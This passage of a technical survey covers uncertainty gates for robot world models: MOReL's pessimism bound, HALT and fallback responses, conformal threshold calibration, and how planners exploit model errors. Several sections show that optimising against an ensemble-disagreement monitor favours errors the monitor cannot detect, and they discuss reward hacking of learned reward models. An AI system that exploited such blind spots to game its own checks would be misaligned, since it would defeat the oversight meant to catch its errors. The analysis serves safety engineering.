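The theorem compares a policy's expected return in the altered problem, J_pess, with its return in the real environment, J_real. Let R_max be the largest possible size of a reward, and set κ = R_max. Let D₀ be the total variation distance between the assumed and actual distributions of starting states. Then every policy satisfies

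J_pess ≤ J_real + 2R_max × D₀ / (1 − γ) + 2γR_max × α / (1 − γ)².

If the detector works and α is small enough, a policy cannot score much better in the altered problem than in reality, which directly limits model exploitation. The proof is based on running the same policy in both. While the policy stays among known combinations, the model and the environment can differ at each step with probability at most α. Once it meets an unknown combination, it receives the lowest possible reward forever in the altered problem, so its reward in the real environment cannot be lower from then on.

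The strength of this guarantee depends heavily on α and γ. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, all returns lie between −100 and 100. If α = 0.01, the last term is 198, almost the full width of that range, so the bound rules out almost nothing. If α = 0.001, the term is 19.8. Long horizons therefore require a very accurate model even in the known region.

The theorem also limits how far J_pess can fall below J_real. The gap is at most the same two terms plus 2R_max × E[γ^T] / (1 − γ), where T is the step at which the policy first meets an unknown combination in the real environment. With γ = 0.99, γ^T is about 0.90 if T is 10 and 0.007 if T is 500. A good policy that stays among known combinations for a long time therefore keeps most of its score. But the discounting also means that meeting an unknown combination late lowers the score only a little, even though a crash at step 500 may do as much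 damage as one at step 10.

The theorem also gives limited support for a safety claim because it concerns average return, and a policy with a high average may still fail badly in some runs. A separate result shows that better algorithms cannot remove the dependence on data. If the best policy needs states and actions that the recordings lack, in the worst case every method that learns from those recordings alone loses as much as MOReL, up to a logarithmic factor.

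Nobody can compute the ideal detector in practice, because it requires a guarantee about the true environment. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and label a combination unknown when the largest pairwise gap between their predictions exceeds a threshold. The theorem does not cover this detector, which labels a combination known even when the networks agree on a wrong answer. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a guarantee for a variant of MOReL with a different, easier-to-construct set of known combinations.

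The practical version still did well in simulation. Without HALT, policies on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d improved at first but could get worse after a few hundred training steps, which suggests exploitation of the model's errors. With HALT, real returns rose almost steadily, and returns in the altered problem never went far above them. The results also depended on the recordings. On Ant, MOReL scored 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with data from a random one.

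### How the response changes the choice of plan

Suppose a warehouse robot compares two six-step plans. The aisle route earns 4 points per step. The shortcut earns 4 points on each of its first two steps and 10 on each of the other four. However, its second step crosses a wet patch, and the training data contains no wet floors. Disagreement is 0.9 on that step and 0.1 on every other step of either plan. The threshold is 0.5, λ and κ are both 10, and there is no discounting.

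| Response | Aisle route | Shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 48 | Shortcut |
| Penalty | 18 | 34 | Shortcut |
| Truncation, zero afterwards | 24 | 8 | Aisle route |
| HALT | 24 | −32 | Aisle route |

With HALT, the shortcut earns 4 points on each of its first two steps and then loses 10 on each of the remaining four, for a total of 8 − 40 = −32.

The penalty deducts 14 points from the shortcut, 9 of them for the wet patch. The shortcut still keeps the 40 points predicted for its last four steps, although those predictions all start from the robot's predicted position after crossing the patch. If the robot slides into a shelf, none of those predictions apply. The penalty would reverse the choice only if λ were above 30.

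Yu and colleagues see an advantage in this leniency because a policy with a soft penalty can take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, while a hard threshold would end the rollout. If the model's prediction about the wet patch is right, the robot loses 24 points by going to HALT. The better choice depends on how often the score is wrong and how harmful a bad crossing would be.

Benchmark results don't show which response is better. Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL with MOPO's published scores on twelve D4RL datasets, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6. MOReL scored higher on all eight Hopper and Walker2d datasets but lower on all four HalfCheetah datasets. The two methods also use different uncertainty scores and training algorithms, so the gap may not come from HALT.

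### Why protection during training ends at deployment

MOPO, RWM-U and MOReL all produce policies that can act without the model, so the robot may not compute the uncertainty score once it is deployed.

Suppose someone spills water on the warehouse floor after training. The policy receives a state and returns an action as usual, and nothing compares the state with the training data. MOReL's theorem doesn't help, because it assumes the detector's guarantee holds in the environment where the policy acts, and the spill has changed that environment.

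Training with HALT also doesn't teach the policy how to recover. If every action in an unfamiliar state is unknown, every action leads to the same endless penalty, and the actions differ only in the reward for the current step. If that reward rises with speed, accelerating scores higher than braking in the altered problem. Yu and colleagues warn that without reliable uncertainty estimates far from the data, a policy may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations.

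To be protected at deployment, the robot must therefore keep running the model, or at least a detector, and must have a response for when the score is too high.

### Rejecting a plan, falling back and stopping

A planner that samples many candidate plans can discard the uncertain ones and execute the best of the rest. If every candidate is too uncertain, the planner needs a default.

Li and colleagues' system for collecting real-world data handles a similar problem. It draws a random velocity command, predicts where the robot will end up and draws again if that position is outside a rectangular safety zone. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it sends a fallback command that drives the robot towards the centre of the zone. The check uses the predicted position and no uncertainty score. The fallback requires the robot's location to be known and the robot to be able to walk normally, so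 it would be little use if the robot had started to slip.

The gate must also trigger early enough for a fallback to work. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between safe and *viable* states. A state is safe if it is not itself a failure, and viable if some policy can, with high probability, keep the system out of failure for a set number of steps. A car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall is in a safe state but not a viable one. A gate that triggers there may have detected the problem correctly, but no fallback can prevent the crash.

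A car that brakes when its model becomes uncertain may brake too late. Suppose it travels at 20 m/s and its model predicts twelve steps of 0.1 seconds, which cover 24 metres. Braking at 5 m/s², the car needs roughly 40 metres to stop. If the model becomes uncertain only about the stretch at the end of its rollout, the car will enter that stretch at almost 13 m/s even if it brakes at once. If the stretch is ice that allows a deceleration of only 1 m/s², the car will slide another 80 metres. To stop within the distance its model covers, braking at 5 m/s², the car would have to drive at 12 m/s or less.

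The ice in this example causes the alarm and also weakens the brakes. Any fallback can have this problem, because it takes over in the conditions that made the model uncertain. A learned fallback, such as the one in UNISafe, also has to generalise to those conditions. Eisele and colleagues' method, Dyna-SAuR, is designed to act earlier by keeping the system in states from which some policy can avoid both failure and uncertain predictions. They point out that safety in the model carries over to the real world only as far as the model is accurate in the region classified as certain. An undetected error can therefore cause both the gate and the fallback to fail.

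Halting is the simplest fallback, and it works where standing still is safe. A slow wheeled robot on a flat warehouse floor can usually stop and wait for a person. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a collision. A robot arm that loses power may drop its load, and one that holds its position may leave the load hanging over someone. A walking robot that freezes its joints in mid-stride can fall. Such machines need a fallback controller that can pull over, lower the load or regain balance, and designers have to test it in the conditions that would trigger it, such as wet floors and unfamiliar objects.

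## Setting the threshold

A threshold τ that suits one model may block everything or nothing on another, because disagreement scores have no common scale. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can set τ from held-out data so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate, but limiting misses requires much stronger assumptions.

### Why disagreement has no natural scale

If five networks predict a robot's position and the variance of their means is 0.04 square metres, the same variance is 400 in square centimetres. Many models avoid physical units by dividing each part of the state by its standard deviation in the training data, but the variance then depends on the dataset. If the recorded positions have a standard deviation of 1 m, a spread of 0.2 m between the networks gives a variance of 0.04. If the standard deviation is 5 m, the same spread gives 0.0016. A latent state has no physical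 units, and its scale depends on how the encoder was trained.

The score also depends on the estimator. Zymla and colleagues set the threshold for their truncation gate from the model's own behaviour early in training. They first train the model on single steps, then on full rollouts for ten iterations, and record the uncertainty at a chosen step of the rollout. The threshold is the median over those ten iterations, averaged over at least three training runs. On the ANYmal-D robot, this rule gave the following values:

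| Estimator | Step used | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 2 | 0.0808 |
| Ensemble | 4 | 0.1062 |
| Ensemble | 6 | 0.1216 |
| Ensemble | 8 | 0.1331 |
| Dropout, 10% of units off | 2 | 0.0828 |
| Dropout, 40% of units off | 2 | 0.1790 |
| Dropout, 80% of units off | 2 | 0.3847 |

The same rule can also produce gates that behave very differently. With the ensemble, disagreement fell during training and rollouts grew longer. With dropout at 10% or 40%, the gate cut every rollout at the minimum length of four steps throughout training. One possible reason is that dropout's variance need not shrink as a model learns, a flaw that Charpentier and colleagues described.

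Further training changes which predictions fall below a fixed threshold. Eisele and colleagues rely on this in Dyna-SAuR, which keeps its threshold fixed while retraining the model on new data, so the region that counts as certain grows. This works if error falls along with uncertainty. If the networks come to agree faster than they become accurate, the same threshold lets through larger errors than before, so it needs to be rechecked after each retraining.

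### A threshold that saves computation

With Zymla and colleagues' gate, training took 924 rollout steps to reach the accuracy that training with fixed 32-step rollouts reached in 3,250, which is 72% fewer. By the end of training, error was also lower with the gate, at 0.288 compared with 0.314 over 32 steps and 0.389 compared with 0.429 over 160 steps.

These figures measure efficiency. The gate's design would make it a poor detector of out-of-distribution predictions. It cannot act before the fourth step, however uncertain the first three are. It also compares the average uncertainty of a batch of rollouts with the threshold. If 99 rollouts score 0.05 and one scores 2.0, the average is 0.0695, below the threshold of 0.0808, so the gate lets all 100 continue.

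In a further experiment, Zymla and colleagues recorded the rollout lengths that the gate had chosen at each stage of training, then trained new models on the same schedule with no uncertainty check. The new models were just as accurate, to within the variation between runs, so the gain came from starting with short rollouts and moving to longer ones. Uncertainty helped to find a good schedule, but the gain didn't depend on the gate stopping the particular rollouts that were wrong.

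### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction replaces such rules of thumb with an argument about ranks. Suppose a designer has one score from each of n held-out trajectories, and a new trajectory arrives. The n + 1 scores are *exchangeable* if they are equally likely to arrive in any order, as they are when all the trajectories are drawn independently from the same source. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so the chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest of the old scores is at least k / (n + 1).

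To keep the false alarm rate at or below α, the designer sets τ to the k-th smallest score, where

k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up.

With 99 trajectories and a rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, because 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95. A new trajectory from the same source exceeds it with probability at most 5%. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) explains that the method works for any fixed model and any data distribution.

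The "+ 1" matters when data is scarce. For a rate of 5%, the designer needs at least 19 trajectories, because with 18 the threshold would be the 19th smallest of 18 scores, which does not exist. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a method for detecting robot failures, omits this correction and therefore describes its error rate as approximate.

The individual steps of a trajectory are not exchangeable, since each one depends on those before it. Seo and colleagues therefore calibrate UNISafe's threshold on whole trajectories:

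1. Compute the disagreement at every step of each held-out trajectory.
2. Give each trajectory a single score, the (1 − α_trans) quantile of its disagreement values. At most a fraction α_trans of its steps then exceed that score.
3. Sort the N trajectory scores and set τ to the k-th smallest, where k = (1 − α_cal) × (N + 1), rounded up.

For a new trajectory from the same source, this gives

P(at least a fraction 1 − α_trans of its steps have u ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − α_cal.

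Suppose there are 99 trajectories of 100 steps each, and both rates are 5%. Each trajectory's score is the 95th smallest of its 100 disagreement values, and the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 scores. At least 95% of new trajectories will then have no more than five steps above the threshold.

This guarantee still allows five alarms per trajectory, so a robot that halts at the first alarm could halt on every familiar trajectory without violating it. Setting α_trans to zero prevents this by scoring each trajectory by its highest value, so that at most 5% of familiar trajectories cause any alarm. But Seo and colleagues found that this made the threshold too high in practice, and the gate missed more out-of-distribution transitions. They blame noise in the disagreement estimates, since one noisy step can raise a trajectory's score.

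The 5% rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. Any particular set gives a threshold somewhat too high or too low, and Seo and colleagues note that the resulting coverage follows a Beta distribution. For their experiment with a real robot arm playing Jenga, they had 30 calibration trajectories and chose a rate of 10%, so the formula selects the 28th smallest score and coverage follows Beta(28, 3). The share of familiar trajectories that exceed the limit on alarms then averages 9.7%, but there is about a 4% chance that it is above 20%.

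### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits false alarms on trajectories like those in the calibration set, but not missed out-of-distribution predictions, because the calibration set contains no such examples. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calibrates its out-of-distribution threshold on familiar data in the same way, so its guarantee also covers only the recognition of familiar states.

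Conformal calibration can limit how often a gate blocks familiar trajectories even if the gate can't detect dangerous ones. Suppose a gate ignores the robot and scores each trajectory with a random number between 0 and 1. Calibrating it to block about 5% of familiar trajectories would set the threshold at about 0.95, and the gate would then let through about 95% of the dangerous ones. Calibration can't make up for a score that doesn't respond to prediction errors, such as disagreement among networks that share the same error.

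A low false alarm rate does not mean that most alarms are real, because that also depends on how common out-of-distribution transitions are. Seo and colleagues write that any transition above the threshold can reliably be classified as out-of-distribution, because familiar transitions rarely exceed it. But suppose one trajectory in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the gate always catches it but also raises an alarm for 5% of the familiar ones. The gate then raises about 50 false alarms for each real one.

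As Seo and colleagues acknowledge, a model can also be wrong about familiar transitions. If the held-out trajectories contain many steps where the model is both uncertain and wrong, those steps raise the threshold, and similar errors later don't halt planning.

### From single steps to whole rollouts

A gate that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step of a sound rollout has a 1% chance of an alarm, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in 15 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. The chance grows quickly with the length of the rollout:

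| False alarms per step | Sound rollouts stopped, 15 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% | over 99% |
| 5% | 54% | 99% | over 99% |

In practice, neighbouring steps tend to have similar scores, so alarms cluster and fewer rollouts are affected. With 15 steps and a 1% false-alarm rate at each, the share of sound rollouts stopped is between 1%, if the alarms always coincide, and 15%, if they never do. To guarantee stopping no more than 5%, however the alarms depend on one another, the designer would need a per-step rate of 0.33%.

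The other solution is to calibrate on the worst step of each rollout. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) does this for a robot arm that must not spill a bottle. The score is the highest spill probability the world model predicts at any step of a proposed action sequence. If it exceeds the threshold, a fallback controller takes over. This score measures predicted danger rather than uncertainty, but the same calculation works for either.

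A single threshold for all steps may also miss unusual predictions early in a rollout. Disagreement usually grows along the rollout, so a threshold high enough for the last step may be too high for the first. *Robot-WATCHDOG* uses a threshold that changes over time. It averages the scores of successful episodes at each moment, finds each episode's largest deviation from that average, and sets the margin from a quantile of those deviations.

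The calibration rollouts must also match the ones the gate will check. A threshold set on 15-step rollouts will cause more false alarms on 100-step ones. A threshold set on recorded transitions may not suit an imagined rollout, where every input after the first is the model's own prediction.

### When new data is unlike the calibration data

Exchangeability fails when the trajectories the gate meets come from a different source than the calibration set. There are several ways for this to happen even if the robot and the model stay the same:

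- A new policy chooses different actions and so reaches different states.
- A planner searches for actions with high predicted scores, which may be rare in the recordings.
- The environment changes, so that the same action has a different result.

Suppose a designer calibrates an error bound to hold for 90% of predictions, using recordings in which 10% of the robot's movements are fast. The error exceeds the bound for 5% of slow movements and 55% of fast ones, or 10% overall. If a new policy makes half of the movements fast, the error will exceed the bound 30% of the time, even though the model is no less accurate for either kind of movement.

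Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this with a published world model and 192 one-step transitions from 15 recorded episodes of a real robot arm picking, pushing and folding. The model's errors were larger for larger movements, with a rank correlation of 0.82. They then resampled the transitions so that large movements were rare in the calibration data and common in the test data. An error bound that should have held for 90% of predictions held for 81.6% under a mild shift, 69.0% under a stronger one and 55.0% under the strongest. No new policy ran on the robot, but the experiment isolates the effect well because the model and the transitions stayed the same.

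If the shift is known, *weighted* conformal prediction can correct for it. Each calibration score counts in proportion to how much more often its state and action occur under the new policy:

w(s, a) = [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)].

Here d is how often the robot visits state s, and π is the probability that it takes action a there. With exact weights, coverage under the strongest shift rose from 55.0% to 91.0%. When the weights are unknown, a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones can estimate them without outcome data. The estimated weights gave 90.9% coverage.

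The correction reduces the effective number of calibration samples. Under the strongest shift, the 500 samples counted as only about 73, because a few heavily weighted ones dominated. Capping the weights at five raised that number to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%.

Mittal and Gupta list three conditions for their guarantee. The predictions must be one-step, the environment must respond to each state and action as before, and every kind of input that occurs under the new policy must also have been possible under the old one. The last two conditions exclude many of the cases a gate is meant to catch. Spilled water, for example, violates the second condition because it changes how the robot responds to its motors. And if the recordings contain no examples of some action, d_old × π_old is zero for that action and the weight is undefined.

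Another approach is to keep the planner near the calibration data. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) calibrates a bound on the model's error and, separately, an ellipsoid in latent space that contains most of the held-out states. The planner may use only plans whose predicted states, including their error margins, stay inside the ellipsoid. This excludes clearly unfamiliar states. But the planner can still visit states inside the ellipsoid more or less often than the recordings did, and if it favours the region where errors are largest, it could exceed the error rate.

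A designer could also calibrate the threshold on trajectories from the planner the robot will use. But changing the threshold changes which plans the planner may execute, and so changes the trajectories. The designer may then need to collect new ones and calibrate again.

### Thresholds that adapt

Online conformal prediction adjusts a bound while the system runs, and doesn't require exchangeable data. In a simple version, the robot compares each prediction with what actually happened and then updates its error bound b:

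b_next = b + η × (m − α),

where m is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 if it did not, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 5% and η = 1 cm, the bound grows by 0.95 cm after each error that exceeds it and shrinks by 0.05 cm after every other prediction. The two balance when one error in 20 exceeds the bound, so the long-run rate approaches 5% even if conditions change.

The long-run rate does not help if the first large error causes a crash. The method also has to observe errors to correct them, and a robot that rejects a plan cannot check whether the prediction was right. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a controller needs a bound on the gap between the real dynamics and a changing model but cannot observe that gap directly. It develops a version of online conformal prediction for this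 case, with guarantees over several steps.

Applying the same rule to the alarm rate of an uncertainty gate would be dangerous. Suppose the gate raises its threshold τ after every alarm and lowers it slightly after every step without one, to keep alarms at 5%. When the robot drives onto ice, disagreement may jump and set off an alarm at every step. The threshold then rises until 95% of the steps on ice pass, although the model has learned nothing about ice. An adaptive gate therefore has to adjust to observed errors rather than to its own alarms.

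Upadhyay's UNIQ recalibrates periodically during training. It learns the value of states from recorded data and becomes more cautious where an ensemble disagrees. To put disagreement on a common scale, UNIQ divides it by a conformal quantile of the mismatch between a state's value and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A result above 1 counts as high uncertainty. This cut-off has no guaranteed false alarm rate because the quantile is computed from the mismatch, not the disagreement. Upadhyay describes the division as a global rescaling.

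Without the rescaling, the score on one Hopper dataset fell from 59.3 to 16.1, though this comparison used a single training run. The quantile took about 300,000 training steps to settle, and Upadhyay notes that its coverage holds at the moment of calibration, not throughout training. UNIQ's results support rescaling disagreement for each task, but because UNIQ never halts a plan, they don't show whether a threshold would catch out-of-distribution predictions.

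### What a limit on misses would require

If a designer has examples of bad predictions, conformal calibration can limit misses too. With 99 bad rollouts, setting τ to the fifth-smallest score gives a new bad rollout about a 5% chance of passing. The limit holds only if future failures resemble the collected ones. It could cover known hazards, such as a robot arm dropping its load, but not failures that nobody anticipated.

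Limiting misses on arbitrary inputs requires an assumption about how the environment can behave where there is no data. The *knows what it knows* (KWIK) learning framework, introduced by Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), makes this assumption explicit. At each step, the learner receives an input and either predicts the output or answers "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction must be within ε of the truth. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay below a fixed limit. An adversary may choose the inputs, so the guarantee would still hold with a planner that searches for the model's weaknesses.

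The simplest KWIK algorithm for a finite set of possible rules and noise-free data keeps every rule that fits the observations so far. If all the remaining rules give the same output, the algorithm predicts it. Otherwise, it returns "don't know", observes the true output and discards the rules that were wrong. Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second patron is there to keep the peace. With ten patrons, there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs. Each "don't know" eliminates at least one pair, so the algorithm needs at most 89 of them to identify both people. Memorising the outcome for every possible group of patrons could take 1,024 "don't know" results.

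Agreement proves accuracy here because the true rule is always among those that remain. An ensemble of five neural networks is only a small sample of the functions that fit the training data, and the true function may not be among them. KWIK has the same weakness if its central assumption fails and the true rule is not in the set the learner considers. The framework then no longer requires the learner's predictions to be accurate.

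Avoiding all mistakes can also require many "don't know" answers. Suppose an outcome occurs only when a certain subset of n yes-or-no conditions all hold, and the learner doesn't know which subset. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can learn the rule with at most n + 1 of them. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) "don't know" answers, which for n = 40 is about a million instead of 41. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study learners that may make a limited number of mistakes in return for fewer refusals. A robot that halts has a further problem, because it doesn't see the true output, as a KWIK learner does after every "don't know".

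Gaussian processes allow a similar guarantee for continuous functions. For each input x, a Gaussian process gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) that grows away from the data. If the true function f is smooth enough, as measured by a norm that comes with the chosen process, and the noise is well behaved, a standard theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β × σ(x) for every x at once.

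The factor β depends on δ, the data and an upper limit on the norm. If β is 3 and σ is 0.1 m, the true position is within 0.3 m of the prediction. With probability 1 − δ, a gate that rejects every x where β × σ(x) exceeds the largest tolerable error therefore has no misses. The bound covers all inputs together, so it also holds for those a planner selects.

However, the designer has to supply the limit on smoothness and can't confirm it from data in places the robot has never been. A sudden change, such as the edge of an icy patch, can violate it. Controllers that use these bounds often need further assumptions. Eisele and colleagues include the best-known example, by Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), among methods that rely on strong assumptions such as known or stable dynamics and an initial safe controller.

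Ensembles of neural networks have no comparable β. Singh's correction factors for RWM-U came from recorded errors rather than a theorem, so they are not guaranteed to hold for data unlike those recordings.

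## Why searching for good plans makes misses matter more

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return, so its search favors plans whose returns the model overestimates. Bad plans can therefore be much more common among the plans a robot executes than among the candidates. If a gate misses only 5% of bad plans, a robot that picked at random from the plans that pass would rarely get a bad one, but a robot that searches for the highest predicted return could get one much more often.

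### How a few misses reach the top

Suppose a planner considers 3,000 candidates, and 300 of them leave the training data and end in a crash. The gate misses 5% of the 300, so 15 bad plans pass. It also wrongly blocks 5% of the 2,700 sound plans, so 2,565 of those pass. About 0.6% of the plans that pass are bad.

Suppose also that the predicted returns of the sound plans are accurate and follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of the 2,565 then scores about 85. The bad plans really return 0, but their predicted returns follow a bell curve of the same width around some other average:

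| Average prediction for the bad plans | Score of the best bad plan | Bad plans in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67 | 0 |
| 60 | 77 | 1 |
| 70 | 87 | 3 |
| 90 | 107 | 10 |

The gate has the same miss rate in every row. With an average of 70, the planner picks a bad plan more than half the time, and with an average of 90 it almost always does. A planner that uses the cross-entropy method would then draw its next candidates around the top ten, so later rounds would contain more plans of the same kind.

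### More candidates and longer horizons

Each candidate in the example has a 0.5% chance of being a bad plan that passes. With 10 candidates, the chance that at least one such plan passes is 5%. With 100 it is 39%, and with 1,000 it is 99%.

A larger search can also find larger errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study language models that score other models' answers, but their mathematics applies to any search over imperfect scores. If very large errors are as rare as in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the winner of N candidates is overrated by at most σ × √(2 ln N) on average, apart from any constant offset. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, derive a worst case that assumes only that the errors have standard deviation σ. The winner can then be overrated by σ × √(N − 1) more than the average candidate. For σ = 1, the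 two limits are:

| Candidates | Large errors as rare as in a bell curve | Only the spread is known |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 256 | 3.3 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 100 |

A gate's misses can be closer to the worst case. In the last row of the crash example, nearly all of the 2,580 plans have zero error, so the standard deviation of the errors is only about 7 points, but the winning plan is overrated by about 107 points.

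The horizon matters too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the real environment. For problems with finitely many states and actions, it proves that almost any imperfect model does so when the choice of policies is wide enough. It also limits the size of the reversal. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let δ be the model's largest one-step error in total variation distance, and let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon. Rearranging the paper's formula, the model can prefer the worse policy by more than ε, while the better one is really ahead by more than ε, only if ε is below

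H(H − 1) / (H − 1 + 1/δ).

With δ = 0.001, this is 0.09 for a horizon of 10 and 9.0 for a horizon of 100. The highest possible return is also ten times larger at the longer horizon, so the possible reversal grows from 0.9% of that return to 9%. The bound is tight, so some environments reach it, but the theorem doesn't establish how often a planner would find those policies.

### Predicted and real returns

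Bakshi and Bose measured the effect of search on simulated robots. Their planner starts with a plan from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour and generates 256 noisy variations on it. It scores them with a reward model trained on people's or a program's judgements of which of two clips was better, then executes the first action of their weighted average. A "harder" search gives more weight to the highest-scoring plans. Most experiments used the true simulator to predict motion, so their errors were in the reward model.

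On HalfCheetah, searching harder lowered the real return from 480 to 262. With the true reward, searching harder raised the return from 884 to 980, so the search itself was not the problem. In another test, the robot picked the highest-scoring of N noisy actions. On a drawer-opening task, picking from 16 actions gave a return of 530, while taking one noisy action without scoring gave 755. With four times as many training judgements, picking the highest-scoring action beat taking a single action at every N tested.

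Ordinary accuracy tests did not detect this. One reward model for the drawer picked the better clip in 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's own candidates correlated at only 0.07 with their true returns.

Errors in predicted motion did less harm. When Bakshi and Bose replaced the simulator with five learned networks but kept the true reward, hard search still beat the imitating policy, by 688 to 412 on HalfCheetah and 1,013 to 898 on the drawer task. These results cover only two tasks, but they show that search can still help when the world model is imperfect.

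*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) also found little evidence that stronger optimisation necessarily leads to more exploitation. It compares the predicted return of each executed plan with the return the agent received. Every planner was too optimistic, by 2.05 to 2.19 with 10-step plans and 2.41 to 2.56 with 30-step plans. Gradient-based planners were about as optimistic as sampling-based ones. Much of this optimism may come from the estimate of reward beyond the end of the plan, which the method trains to lean towards good outcomes. The increase with plan length is only suggestive, because the 10-step figures pool a larger set of models.

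### Removing or tightening the gate

The most direct way to test a gate is to compare results with it on and off, as Herremans and colleagues did on the Reacher arm. Their planner started from a policy trained with MBPO and searched for better actions in seven rounds, using rollouts of up to five steps and a truncation threshold of 0.05. They trained five policies from different random seeds and averaged results over 20 test episodes for each.

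Without truncation, the planner did worse than the policy it was meant to improve, but Herremans and colleagues show this only in a plot and don't report how much worse it did.

The result is good evidence that model exploitation can cancel the benefit of planning. But the test was unusually demanding, because the planner's deliberate shifts towards worse states pushed the model further from its data than an ordinary search would. The study didn't test a second planner, which lacked these shifts, without its gate, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary planner would lose without one.

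The threshold also took a lot of tuning. Herremans and colleagues increased the shifts until performance under normal conditions collapsed, lowered the threshold to restore it, and repeated both steps until robustness stopped improving. Their final threshold for Hopper was 5.0, a hundred times the value for Reacher.

A stricter gate is not always safer. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained policies on rollouts from an ensemble of 100 networks, where MBPO uses five. They set the threshold at a quantile of the disagreement in the recorded data. At 1.0, a rollout ends only when disagreement exceeds the highest value anywhere in the recordings. These are the average scores over twelve D4RL datasets:

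| Quantile | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80.1 |
| 0.999 | 69.6 |
| 0.99 | 45.1 |
| 0.9 | 22.5 |

The stricter gates failed because they cut rollouts short. After the last step, the method adds a learned estimate of all future reward, discounted by γ for each step already taken. With γ = 0.99, the estimate keeps 95% of its weight after five steps but only 5% after 300. In short rollouts, the policy could exploit errors in this value estimate instead of errors in the model, and the estimated values rose far above the real returns.

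The comparison favours the loosest gate somewhat, because Ni and colleagues tuned their other settings with the quantile at 1.0. Their method also doesn't penalise uncertainty, and such a penalty might have restrained the value estimates. Still, any planner that adds a value estimate to a truncated rollout can be misled by errors in that estimate, which disagreement between dynamics networks doesn't measure.

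### Does the gate remove the plans that matter?

The crash example assumes that the gate misses a random 5% of the bad plans, which may not be true. If disagreement tends to be highest where the model overrates a plan most, the gate is most likely to block the most overrated plans. The 15 bad plans that pass might then have an average predicted return of 60 instead of 90, and the planner would usually choose a sound plan. A gate with a 5% miss rate could therefore work very well or very badly, depending on which plans it misses.

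Some evidence supports this reply. The disagreement penalty that Tian and colleagues tested raised success on their Wall task, and the gate on Reacher evidently blocked enough harmful rollouts. Bakshi and Bose tried a similar penalty, subtracting the standard deviation of five reward models' scores from their average. On the drawer task with computer-generated judgements, this raised the return under hard search from 504 to 801.

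The same penalty did not help on every task. On a plate-sliding task, the return was 406 with the penalty and 436 without it. On the drawer task with human judgements, the robot opened the drawer in only one of ten runs. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the penalty works when the planner reaches states that only some of the reward models overrate, and fails when all of them overrate the same wrong plan. Disagreement among the models underestimated the spread of the true errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

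Afrin and Shihab show why this can happen. Suppose each of J networks has an error made of a shared part with variance C and an individual part with variance U, all independent. Then:

- the variance of the average prediction's error is C + U/J;
- the expected disagreement is U × (J − 1)/J.

With five networks, C = 4 and U = 0.1, the error variance is 4.02 and the disagreement is 0.08. With C = 0 and U = 4, the error variance is only 0.8 but the disagreement is 3.2. A gate would be more likely to accept the first ensemble's predictions, although their errors are much larger. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the networks' outputs alone can recover the shared error, because the outputs would be the same if that error were part of the truth.

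### Training against the disagreement score

Once a gate or penalty is part of the search, the planner looks for plans with a high predicted return and low disagreement between the networks. These include good plans in situations similar to the training data, but also bad plans that all the networks overrate. The search therefore favours the errors that the gate can't detect.

Policies trained on imagined rollouts face more of this pressure than a planner that starts over at each step, because training can adjust them many thousands of times against the same networks. A penalty also rewards every reduction in disagreement between the networks, whereas a threshold treats all plans below it the same.

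So far, training against disagreement seems to have helped more than it has hurt. The penalty in Zymla and colleagues' experiments and the HALT state in MOReL both kept imagined returns closer to those in the simulator. But a smaller gap in average return can hide a few confident errors. A stricter test would replay the penalised policy's low-disagreement steps in the simulator and check whether the prediction errors were also small. Lu and colleagues ran a similar replay test, but on policies trained without a penalty, so training did not steer those policies towards errors that the networks share.

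These failures can happen without an attacker, but Wang and colleagues note that people can also cause them deliberately by manipulating a world model's data or observations.

### Remedies

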